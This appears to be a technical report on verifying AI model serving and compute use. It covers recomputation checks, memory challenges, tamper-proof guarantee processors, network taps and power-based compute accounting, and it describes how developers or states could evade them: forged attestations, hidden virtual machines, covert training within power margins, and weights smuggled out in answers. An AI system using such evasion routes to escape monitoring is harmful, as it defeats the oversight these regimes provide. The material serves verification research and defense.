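Even without tampering, the same model may not give exactly the same result for the same input, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101. GPUs split long sums into parts, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other users' questions the chip is processing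 at the same time. In models with many specialised parts, small differences can also send a token to a different part.

These differences rarely matter, but they can decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same question through one model gave 80 different answers, although the software always chose the top-scoring token. On fixed hardware, special software can remove most of this variation by always adding numbers in the same order, but large services use several types of chip.

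Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how far each token is from the one that the checking server would have chosen. Many services choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The seed lets the checking server generate the same random numbers. For each token in the answer, it calculates:

gap = highest total − total for the token in the answer

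If "tablet" has a total of 7.31 on the checking server and "pill" has 7.30, rounding could explain why the developer's server chose "pill". If "pill" has a total of only 4.10, rounding is a poor explanation. The verifier averages the gaps between such totals over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest servers. At each position, it starts from the developer's text, so one early difference does not affect the rest of the comparison.

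More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues then altered three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters and measured how well the gaps separated altered runs from honest ones at a false alarm rate of up to 1%. They could detect a model quantised to four bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens, about a page of text. Detecting a subtler change, which compressed the model's working memory during a conversation, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

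The test was weaker when honest servers used different hardware. For the 30-billion-parameter model, it missed a small increase in the randomness of the answers and a bug that affected 1% of tokens. It could detect both when the two servers had the same hardware and software. Hugging Face's widely used program differed so much from the others that the researchers left it out of the honest group. The developer and verifier should therefore agree in advance which chips and programs are acceptable.

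The developer can also save a compressed summary of the model's activations with each answer. With these summaries, Karvonen and colleagues could detect four-bit quantisation from two tokens. But the summaries show only that the model processed the text, so a dishonest developer could write an answer by hand, run it through the genuine model and submit a perfect summary.

Rinberg and colleagues developed their system to stop an attacker from smuggling out a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. If the checks leave only one or two plausible tokens at each position, the attacker has little room to hide anything. On a 30-billion-parameter model, they estimate that less than 0.5% of the traffic could carry stolen information, which would stretch a one-day theft to more than 200 days. The paper's abstract gives the false alarm rate as under 1%, while its introduction gives 0.01%. Because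 the detector judges single tokens, a rate of 1% would produce about five false alarms in a 500-token answer, while 0.01% would produce about one in every 20 such answers.

The approach requires trusting the checking server and the log instead of the chip. An attacker could approve anything by controlling the server, or avoid the check by keeping answers out of the log. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using several servers run by independent teams. The checking server also has access to the weights and the users' conversations, so a developer is unlikely to let an outsider run one without a secure facility. This is less of an obstacle for a developer that mainly worries about its own insiders.

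If two companies have the model, a verifier can instead compare their answers. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol for settling disagreements when at least one company is honest. The verifier asks each company for a commitment to its result halfway through the calculation. If the two results match, the disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. Repeating this narrows a calculation of a trillion steps to a single disputed step in about 40 rounds, and the verifier then checks that step itself. The two companies' arithmetic would need to give exactly the same results, or rounding differences alone could start a dispute.

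### How many answers to check

Suppose 1% of the hospital's answers secretly come from another model. Each randomly chosen answer then has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the chance that 300 checks find at least one false answer is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This assumes that a check always recognises a false answer. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that the verifier needs 460 checks for a 99% chance of finding one. The total number of answers hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work as well for ten million answers as for one million. The share of false answers matters much more. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to reach 95%.

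Real checks miss some false answers and reject some genuine ones. If each check recognises only half of the false answers, the chance of catching at least one in 300 checks drops from 95% to 78%. If 1% of genuine answers fail the check, an honest developer has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks. A single alarm is therefore a reason to look more closely, for example by repeating the check on matching hardware, but not proof of cheating.

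Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs more affordable. The developer could commit to all its answers for the month, let the hospital choose 300 at random, and prove only those. If each question and answer together came to 4,096 tokens, 300 proofs at Sable's price would cost about $19 and take one GPU less than eight hours. The developer has to commit before the hospital chooses, or it could replace false answers after learning which ones had been chosen.

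Random checks are unlikely to find rare, targeted changes. If one answer in a million is false, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. But if a doctor suspects a particular answer, the hospital can request a check of that answer, as long as the developer has kept the necessary records.

### Testing what is in a chip's memory

A verifier can also look for evidence that a chip holds the declared model. In a memory challenge, the verifier asks for a calculation that uses many randomly chosen parts of the weights, and sets a deadline that the chip can meet only if the weights are already in its memory. Suppose a chip reads its own memory at 3,000 gigabytes per second but can fetch data from elsewhere at only 50 gigabytes per second. A challenge that covers 30 gigabytes would take 0.01 seconds with the weights in memory and at least 0.6 seconds without them.

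The verifier has to know the right answer without seeing the weights. The January auditor could prepare a few thousand challenges and answers while it has access to the model. The hospital could use each challenge only once, since the developer could store the answer afterwards. The developer might also forward a challenge to another chip that holds the weights, so the verifier would need to challenge all the chips at the same time.

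A proof of erasure shows that a chip's memory contains only the data a verifier sent. The verifier fills the memory with random data and then asks rapid questions about it. Random data cannot be compressed, so a chip that kept a hidden model would not have room for all the data and would get some answers wrong or miss the deadline. The verifier could then have the developer load the declared weights and fill the remaining space with random data.

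Both tests show what is in memory at one moment. They do not show that the chip used the declared weights to write a particular answer, and the developer could change the contents between tests. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes the tests as a possible foundation for verification, in a proposal by Mauricio Baker of RAND, a research institute. It reports no test results, so it gives no evidence of how well they would work on real AI chips. One advantage is that they might not need new hardware in the data centre.

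### Choosing a method

The ways to check a calculation that need the least computing power tend to reveal the most. Rerunning answers takes little computing power, but a second party must have the weights. A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights but takes dozens of times as much computation as producing the answer. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) need little computing power and keep the weights private, but they fail if the developer can extract a chip's keys.

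| Method | Cost | Privacy | What the verifier has to trust | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | 1–3% slower when well configured, up to 40% with common default settings | Can hide the model, the questions and the tests | The chip's manufacturer, the attested software and the physical security of the machine | In commercial use |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 70–95 times the original computation for FlashProve | Hides the model from the verifier, but the developer sees the questions | The cryptography, the checking software and the original commitment | Public prototypes for models with up to 400 billion parameters |
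| Sampled proof of the trace | Milliseconds per answer for a 7-billion-parameter model | Reveals some weights with every proof | That a cheating developer runs a clearly different model and cannot forge its trace | Research prototype |
| Recomputation | Well under 1% extra computation to check 1% of answers | The checking server sees the weights and the conversations | The checking server, the log and the random selection | Open-source tools, tested on models with up to 30 billion parameters |
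| Memory challenge or proof of erasure | Interrupts the chip's normal work during each test | Can hide the weights if an auditor prepares the challenges | The timing, and that no other chip supplies the answers | Proposal |

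## Hardware built for verification

The methods compared so far either rely on chips designed for other work or try to avoid trusting a chip at all. Some researchers instead propose adding hardware to data centres solely to produce evidence. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a box with a second processor that reports on the chip's work, a design they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned their report. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever trust the same processor and proposes simple devices on the data centre's cables instead.

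Both designs address a harder case than the hospital's. A state that runs its own data centre could use attacks such as TEE.fail to forge ordinary attestations.

### A second processor in a sealed box

A trusted execution environment (TEE) gives no evidence about work that the owner runs outside it. In a flexHEG, data and instructions reach the AI chip only through a second processor, the guarantee processor, which can therefore observe every job. It can count operations, hash data, encrypt outgoing data and sign statements about what it records. Because it is much simpler than an AI chip, its makers could publish the whole design without revealing trade secrets.

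Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss where to put the guarantee processor. If it is close to the AI chip's core, it has access to more information but has to work faster. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs, and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. They favour the network card, which sits on the slowest of these connections and which operators can already replace with another company's product.

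From there, the guarantee processor could also read parts of the AI chip's memory and redo random pieces of its arithmetic. With 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, it could double-check the work of one of that chip's 192 computing units. But a skilled attacker might falsify the memory readings on their way to the card, so a guarantee processor built into the chip itself would be more secure.

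The box protects the guarantee processor's signing key from physical attack. A mesh of fine conductors runs through the walls, and its electrical properties change if a probe cuts through it. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, and sudden changes in voltage or temperature, and a battery keeps them running if someone unplugs the machine. When any sensor detects tampering, a separate circuit erases the secrets on both chips, including the signing key, so the owner can no longer sign statements in that device's name. The guarantee processor does not control this circuit, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

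In April 2025, four sealed security processors, made by IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because secretly training a large model would take many chips.

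Cooling is another problem, because Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat and each opening for air or coolant gives an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest blowing the air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the chip, or using a closed liquid loop that transfers its heat out through the box's wall. A box around a whole rack would be quicker to design than a box around each chip. But repairing a single chip might then mean opening the rack, so operators would need to install spares.

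### How receipts add up

The guarantee processor's signed statements work like receipts. Suppose a developer wants to prove that it trained a model, K, with fewer than L operations, without revealing the exact number. Three devices did the work:

1. The guarantee processors on devices A, B and C count the operations and sign receipts stating that the devices contributed X, Y and Z operations to K.
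2. The receipts travel with the intermediate results, and each guarantee processor that receives one checks its signature.
3. A guarantee processor adds the figures and signs a new receipt: K took X + Y + Z operations.
4. It compares the sum with L and signs a final receipt stating only that K took less than L.

If X is 4 × 10²¹, Y is 3 × 10²¹, Z is 2 × 10²¹ and L is 10²², the sum is 9 × 10²¹, which is below L, so the developer can release the final receipt. The verifier checks that a genuine guarantee processor signed the receipt and ran the agreed code. It does not learn the exact total, the number of devices or how they shared the work. The parties should fix L in advance, because answers about many limits would gradually reveal the total.

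Simple addition overcounts operations when devices send results back and forth. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, one device performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If the first device adds this total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000.

Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate figure for every device. The returning result lists 2,000 for the first device and 1,000 for the second. For each device, the guarantee processor keeps the higher of the old and new figures, so the first device's figure stays at 2,000 and the total is 3,000. A log covering a million devices would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips normally exchange.

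A developer could also try to restart the count by training a model up to the limit, exporting the weights, and loading them into a new run as ordinary data. To counter this, the guarantee processors could accept large files only if an auditor had vouched for their hashes, or only after a long delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

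A developer could still train several specialised models, each below the limit, and send each question to the most suitable one. No receipt would show that the models formed one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be less capable because its parts are smaller, so they suggest setting the limit lower to allow for this.

### Claims that cover a whole period

An attestation in June does not show whether the developer switched the safety filter off in April and restored it in May. Receipts could cover the months between attestations, because the guarantee processor observes everything that enters or leaves the chip.

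First, the developer would show where the weights have been. Suppose device D1 holds the model and the developer wants to copy it to D2 and D3. The guarantee processor on D1 encrypts the weights with a new key, encrypts that key separately for D2 and D3, and records both transfers in a log. No other device can decrypt the copies. D2 and D3 keep the same kind of log. If D1's log lists transfers only to D2 and D3, and their logs list none to any other device, the guarantee processors can sign a statement that the weights have only ever been on these three devices. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic between neighbouring GPUs would take about 3% of an H100's computing power.

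To show that the model has never run without its filter, the guarantee processors would also issue a receipt for each answer, containing the hashes of the weights and the filter. If every copy of the model is on a listed device, and every receipt from those devices since January includes the filter's hash, the hospital can conclude that nobody has used the model without it. The devices can check the receipts themselves and release only this conclusion.

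Both claims need complete records. If D3's log is missing for a week in March, nobody can say what happened to its copy that week. The model must also have been trained on flexHEG devices, or the developer could have kept an earlier copy on an ordinary disk. Fine-tuning changes the hash, so the logs have to cover every model made from the original weights. An attacker who extracts the keys from a single device could copy the weights and sign a false log, so each extra device adds a risk.

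To show that it trained no other model in secret, the developer would need compute accounting, which checks that the receipts add up to all the available computing capacity. Petrie and colleagues describe their mechanisms as rough sketches and are not confident that all of them would work in practice.

### Verification, commitments and rules

A flexHEG set up only for verification lets its owner switch off the filter. The owner could not then get a receipt stating that the filter had always been on, and the verifier would have to decide how to respond.

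With a binding commitment, the owner programs the chips so that for a fixed time, such as six months, they run the model only with the filter. The owner cannot cancel the commitment early, and others can check that it is in place. Two rival states could make the same commitment and renew it well before it expires. If one failed to renew, the other would have some warning.

A rule lets someone other than the owner decide what the chip will run. This could be a regulator, or a group of five states, any three of which must sign each change. An owner might refuse to install a new rule, so the chip would need a licence that expires, and would stop working unless the licence was renewed. A stop signal would be less reliable because the owner could block it. Licences also let their issuer shut down a data centre. Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting this power with a basic set of permitted uses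 that nobody can revoke, but then nobody could reliably fix a mistake in that set.

Commitments and rules also need a stronger box than verification, for which it can be enough that inspectors would notice a broken seal. To enforce a rule, the box has to disable the AI chip before the owner can separate it from the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne consider disabling the chip with a surge from charged capacitors, with many tiny connections that permanently change its circuits, or with nanothermite, which would burn it. Only the capacitors look easy to add to existing hardware.

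Dalrymple, who originated the idea, wanted the chips to enforce internationally agreed rules entirely by themselves. They would never have to report to an authority, and governments would not need to know where they were or who owned them. The rules would also restrict future rules, so that no update could introduce surveillance. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably infeasible for the first versions, for several reasons:

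- A chip cannot detect malicious intent. The same search for software flaws could help someone repair a system or attack it.
- Nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check them, especially if the developer is trying to cheat.
- Nobody could justify relying completely on the hardware before it had been in wide use. Early versions would need inspections, and inspectors would need to know where the chips were.
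- Restricting future updates would require an exact definition of a "backdoor", and permanent code that was correct from the start.
- States might see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty, and those with the power to write the rules might not agree to limit themselves.

They therefore widened the definition of flexHEG to include devices that only verify claims. Better engineering could make the hardware more trustworthy, but it would not give the chip information about a user's intentions.

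### The case against a shared processor

Even for verification alone, both sides have to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design, monitoring the factories and taking apart random samples. Cankaya thinks rival states could not establish joint trust in any complex chip this way. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by altering the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so it is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

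Cankaya also cites nuclear arms control, where researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust to verify treaties, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable state.

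Petrie and Aarne partly anticipate this objection by suggesting that each device include guarantee processors from several manufacturers and compare their results. Cankaya builds the whole system around a similar comparison, in which each side relies on its own computer and releases a result only if the computers' results match.

The parts that both sides have to trust contain no computing circuits. The most important is the optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one fibre leaves through both. Either side can remove a splitter and examine it under a microscope.

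The design also assumes that a state that cheats wants to stay hidden. If a state openly removes the equipment, the others know at once that it has left the agreement. A state that cheats in secret has to escape every check, so random checks can deter it if the likely penalty outweighs the gain.

### One request through the low-trust system

Suppose a doctor sends a question to a model in a monitored data centre. The first part of the process runs continuously:

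1. A gateway decrypts the question and sends it along a monitored cable to a group of AI chips. The answer comes back along the same cable.
2. A device called an active warden changes details of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, such as port numbers and exact timing. Where it needs random numbers, both sides help to generate them, so neither can choose them.
3. A network tap, a device that copies traffic from a cable, hashes the traffic in groups of packets. It does not interpret the contents, so one hash may cover part of the doctor's question and part of an unrelated file.
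4. The hashes leave through an optical fibre. A splitter gives the prover a copy, and the prover recalculates the hashes to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
5. The prover's equipment receives the light signal and sends a new one, which removes any message hidden in the light or its timing. Another splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the hashes have not changed.
6. Both sides store the hashes and the times they arrived. The prover also stores the traffic and a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request.

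The verifier now has a commitment to the traffic but cannot read it. The second part may happen months later:

1. The verifier selects hashes at random, which happen to include the doctor's. It sends the selection through a one-way connection to an isolated room inside the prover's data centre.
2. The prover supplies the original traffic, the manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the calculation.
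3. The room contains three computer systems, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each checks the traffic against the hashes, reconstructs the question and answer, and runs the model again.
4. Each system checks whether the model and its use were allowed. If all three agree, the verdict leaves the room and both sides receive it.

Running the model again requires fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Cankaya therefore pairs them with a small trusted device. The device gives the AI chip the question but withholds the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip cannot copy it. The device then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one.

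The comparison requires an exact match, which rounding differences could prevent. Cankaya proposes that the prover record the type of chip, the software, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. Another computer can then repeat the additions in the same order, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a model of 4 billion parameters, using software not yet optimised for speed.

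If the prover cannot supply traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the check. If the answers differ, the prover's records may be false or the equipment may be faulty, so the two sides have to investigate. If the three systems disagree, no verdict leaves the room, and the two sides again investigate. Each failure can reveal one bit about the private data, so a dishonest verifier could program its system to disagree. The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand how many faults they will tolerate.

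### What the taps would miss

The taps cover only data centres that the verifier knows about. Cankaya and colleagues leave the search for hidden ones to other methods. A state could evade the system by using a secret data centre, without tampering with any taps.

In a known data centre, guards, cameras and sensors have to ensure that all traffic passes through the taps. They would monitor who enters, which machines people touch, how the cables run, and whether servers emit suspicious radio or sound signals. Cankaya considers it realistic to limit these hidden signals to less than a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, while a 500-token answer would take less than ten seconds. The limit is therefore much better at stopping the theft of a secretly trained model than at stopping the use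 of an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

Instructions hidden in users' questions can also enter through the taps. Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on such messages, since people can write whatever they like. The taps at the data centre's edge make it harder to get the results of secret work out, but they do not directly prevent the work itself.

The isolated room needs even stricter protection, because the verifier's computer handles the prover's weights and customers' data there, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room might need only three racks of equipment, which would make it easier to guard than the whole data centre. The three systems need to differ in both hardware and software, or an attacker could exploit the same flaw in all of them.

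Training a model is harder to monitor than serving it. A group of a few hundred AI chips can serve a model without exchanging much data with other groups, so the taps only have to handle questions, answers and files. In a large training run, many more chips constantly exchange data, so the verifier would have to either treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap much faster internal cables, probably taking only random samples of the traffic.

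### Comparing the two designs

| | FlexHEG | Low-trust system |
|---|---|---|
| Adding it to existing hardware | Possible with a new network card and an outer enclosure, but more secure when built into new chips | Attaches to the cables of existing data centres |
| Time to deploy | 2–4 years if integration is easy, or 3.7–7.9 years if built into new chips | Intended to take weeks or months |
| Privacy | The guarantee processor has access to the work but can release only a signed conclusion | Hashes leave the data centre, and the verifier's computer processes samples inside it |
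| What both sides must trust | The guarantee processor, the enclosure and the factories | The optical parts and the physical monitoring |
| What each side must trust separately | Its own checks of the design and samples | Its own computers |
| Effect on violations | Can detect them or, with rules, prevent them | Detects them afterwards |

The time estimates are not directly comparable. Petrie and Aarne's longer estimate starts when the chip manufacturer begins work and includes the years new chips take to replace old ones. Cankaya's figure of weeks or months is a requirement for the finished design, and much of the engineering still has to be done. But the low-trust system does have a speed advantage, because it does not depend on Nvidia or another manufacturer changing its chips. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that operators can add taps at different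 levels of any AI data centre's network.

In exchange for that speed, the prover has to admit inspectors and either store its traffic or be able to reproduce it exactly for as long as the agreement requires. FlexHEG could eventually need less outside supervision, but Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to need inspections too, along with a register of chips. A state that refuses inspections could therefore use neither design at first.

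The low-trust system is probably the better choice for an agreement between rival states in the next few years. FlexHEG could be more useful to the hospital, which may be willing to trust a manufacturer and would benefit from a signed statement covering the months since the audit. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that data centre companies could use such hardware to prove that nobody had altered or sabotaged their customers' work. This commercial demand could pay for some of the development before any treaty exists.

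### What exists in late 2026

Parts of both designs exist, but most of the new hardware is still being specified or in early tests. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne mentioned a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. Power readings are hard to fake without altering the hardware. They can help distinguish types of work, but they would not show which model produced an answer or whether its filter was on.

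Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project that pits builders of verification hardware against people trying to break it. One design uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, on a card that manages the server. It starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware and signs power readings. The project's targets are to estimate an H100's computing work from its power use with an error of at most 10%, and to detect when someone moves GPUs without permission or sends more network traffic than allowed. Petrie and Aarne note that this type of card is easy to replace but is not on the main path for data, which may make it easier for an attacker to feed the card false readings.

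Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports first experiments on Nvidia H200s with the memory wipes used in proofs of erasure. It estimates that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mainly because its disks are slow. Without the disks, wiping one GB200 compute tray would take an estimated 43 minutes. A weekly wipe would therefore take up about 14% of the system's time with the disks and less than half a percent without them. Leaving out the disks would be safe only if the verifier had another way to make sure that they held no hidden data.

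Network taps are a mature technology. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange company, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and record its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University have built an active warden from a programmable network switch. Cankaya wants a simpler version with its logic fixed in an FPGA, but nobody has built one yet. Amodo is testing whether splitters work reliably at the speeds used inside AI clusters.

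Cankaya and colleagues have specified a device that combines the taps, the warden and the cross-checks, but have not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Petrie and Aarne outline a flexHEG programme costing $10 million to $100 million, with separate projects for the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the record of operations and the automatic checks.

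Neither estimate covers the testing that rival states would demand. According to Lucid Computing, a review by Amodo rates testing against determined attackers as one of the least developed parts of the field. Cankaya warns that a state could build its own copy of the system, practise attacks on it in secret, and use only those that worked reliably.

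## Combining attestation, software analysis and inspection in one regime

A working regime would combine attestation with code review, random checks and visits by inspectors, so that a cheat who has practised against one device still has to beat every other check. Suppose a regulator lets a company run a data centre with 10,000 GPUs on the condition that, for a year, the site serves only model M, which passed tests E, and every answer passes through safeguard S.

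### One rule, checked for a year

The parties first have to settle what the rule means, including whether a quantised copy of M counts as M and whether engineers may run hardware tests at night. In this example, M is one file with one hash, blocked questions get a fixed refusal, and the company must declare every other job in advance.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence that does the work | Who sees what |
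|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, January | The company lists every GPU and every kind of job, and publishes hashes of M, S and the serving software | The company's word, which the hashes fix in place | The regulator sees the list and the hashes, but not the weights |
| Analysis, January | An auditor reads and rebuilds the code of S and the loader, then runs E inside a TEE | Code review and an attested score | The auditor sees the code but not the weights, the company never sees E, and the regulator gets the score |
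| Deployment, from February | Each server attests to the approved software and signs its answers | Hardware signatures | The regulator sees hashes but no conversations |
| Random checks, every month | Isolated machines rerun 300 answers that the regulator picks, and inspectors arrive unannounced to count GPUs | Recomputation and the inspectors' own observations | The machines see the weights and conversations but release only "match" or "no match" |
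| Update, May | The company makes S stricter and submits a signed update record | An attested record of the change, and the auditor's judgement that the old score still applies | The auditor reads the new code, and a public log shows everyone that S has changed |

Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. Attestation shows that S was running, and the auditor's review gives some reason to think that S works. If the company extracted a signing key from one of its own processors, as in TEE.fail, it could sign another model's answers as M's. Recomputation could expose this, because M would be unlikely to reproduce those answers.

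The company trained M, so it also has its own copies. A key server that releases weights only to approved software can stop a cloud company from running M without S, but it can't stop a developer that already has the weights. The regulator can therefore enforce the rule only at sites where it can check all the work.

### Work that attestation does not show

Proof that M is running at the site does not rule out other software running there too. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second confidential virtual machine on the same server that runs a different model or lacks the monitoring. The hardware isolates the two virtual machines from each other, so the approved one cannot detect the second, and the approved one's attestation remains valid.

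Even a small hidden share of a company's computing capacity could matter. Gloria Z imagines a company with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the company secretly used 1% of this capacity, it would have 10¹⁷ operations a second. At full speed, it would take 116 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed. Real training does not reach full speed, but at half speed it would take 231 days, still well within the year.

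Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate declared uses of computing power from undeclared ones, and divide each into two tasks. For declared uses, the verifier has to check that:

- the work happened as the company described it
- the work complied with the rules.

For undeclared uses, it has to check that:

- known data centres did no other large-scale work
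- no hidden data centres exist.

A rational cheater will target the task the verifier does worst, so the regime is only about as strong as its weakest part. A cheater could also spread a violation across several tasks so that each part is too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for each task to allow for this.

Some rules require only part of this work. A hospital paying for M needs to know that M produced its answers, not what the company does with its other GPUs, so it needs evidence only about declared work. The regulator's rule allows only M, so the regulator also needs evidence about everything else the company runs.

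Attestation does little to help find a hidden site, because nobody can request attestation from a server they don't know about. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft of Cankaya's low-trust proposal, objected that the scheme needs at least trusted chip tracking. The reply accepted this but treated the problem as more political than technical. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction. Inspectors would check the chips' locations and owners, and satellite images and suppliers' records could help find suspicious buildings. Chips sold before the scheme began would be harder to trace.

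Researchers disagree about how small a hidden site must be before inspectors can safely ignore it. Baker and colleagues concentrate on work that takes thousands of chips several months. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that happens, inspectors will have to look for much smaller sites.

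### Accounting for all the computing power

The simplest form of compute accounting compares the hours a site's chips could have worked with the hours its declared jobs would need. In a 30-day month, 10,000 GPUs provide 7.2 million GPU-hours. Suppose the company running them proves that it carried out 1.17 × 10²⁵ operations that month, and the regulator assumes that each GPU ran at 50% of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The declared work would account for 6.5 million GPU-hours, leaving 700,000 unexplained. But if the company's software ran at 45% of peak speed, the same work would have taken the whole month. The regulator therefore can't use this comparison to tell an honest company with slightly inefficient software from one that is hiding about a tenth of its capacity.

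Electricity meters provide a separate check, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work a company could hide from a perfect meter. The energy needed for an operation varies with the chip's voltage, the number format and even the numbers involved, and the company controls all of these. Suppose 100 declared operations could honestly cost 2 to 3 joules each. The regulator has to accept any total up to 300 joules. If the company does the work for 200, it has 100 joules left, enough for 100 hidden operations at 1 joule each. In general:

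hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × (highest cost − lowest cost) + spare energy from cooling and other overheads) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time left over from the declared work. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format, but 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. If the declared 16-bit work takes half the available time, the chip can perform as many 8-bit operations in the other half as it could have performed 16-bit operations in the whole period.

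Using measurements from A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found that a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. This is a cautious upper limit, but a cheating schedule that matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions they considered, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work at known chip settings. Applied to Gloria Z's data centre, with the hidden work running at full speed, these percentages give the following times:

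| Hidden share of capacity | Basis | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116% | Upper limit with a power meter alone | 1 day | 100 days |
| 41% | Cheating schedule with matched energy use | 3 days | 282 days |
| 5.9% | Upper limit under the strictest conditions | 20 days | 5.4 years |
| 1% | Gloria Z's example | 116 days | 32 years |

Power accounting could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations at a site of this size, but only if the company accepts strict conditions. Power accounting alone could not enforce a limit of 10²⁴. The margin of error would have to be smaller at a larger site, and would have to shrink at any site as chips and training methods improve.

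The pattern of a chip's power use can reveal more than the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, serving, training and other work. A program learned the pattern of the declared work and flagged anything different. Without needing examples of cheating, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a whole day's recordings, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds.

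These results come from one GPU running a model of 168 million parameters, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. The method also depends on recordings that contain only the declared work. Adding 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches of declared work used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss every stretch of the hardest disguise to spot, without raising extra alarms that might have revealed the problem. In the regulator's regime, inspectors would have to supervise these recordings. They would also need several sessions, because a detector based on a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

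Kimpson recommends testing the detector with work known to be training. The test run has to resemble the hidden work closely. The corrupted detector still caught more than 99% of ordinary training, so a regulator who tested it only with ordinary training would wrongly conclude that it worked.

### Six layers and their independence

Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers. Each layer groups similar methods that, if fully developed, could cover all four tasks without the other layers.

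| Layer | Possible use at the example site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Attest to the software and log every job | The company controls the chips, and the regulator may distrust their makers |
| Network taps | Compare traffic with the declared jobs | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Look for unexplained power use | The margin of error leaves room for hidden work |
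| Whistleblower programmes | Let engineers report an undeclared job | Few people may know about it, and they may be loyal to the company |
| Interviews | Compare what different employees say | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Search for hidden sites and secret orders | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

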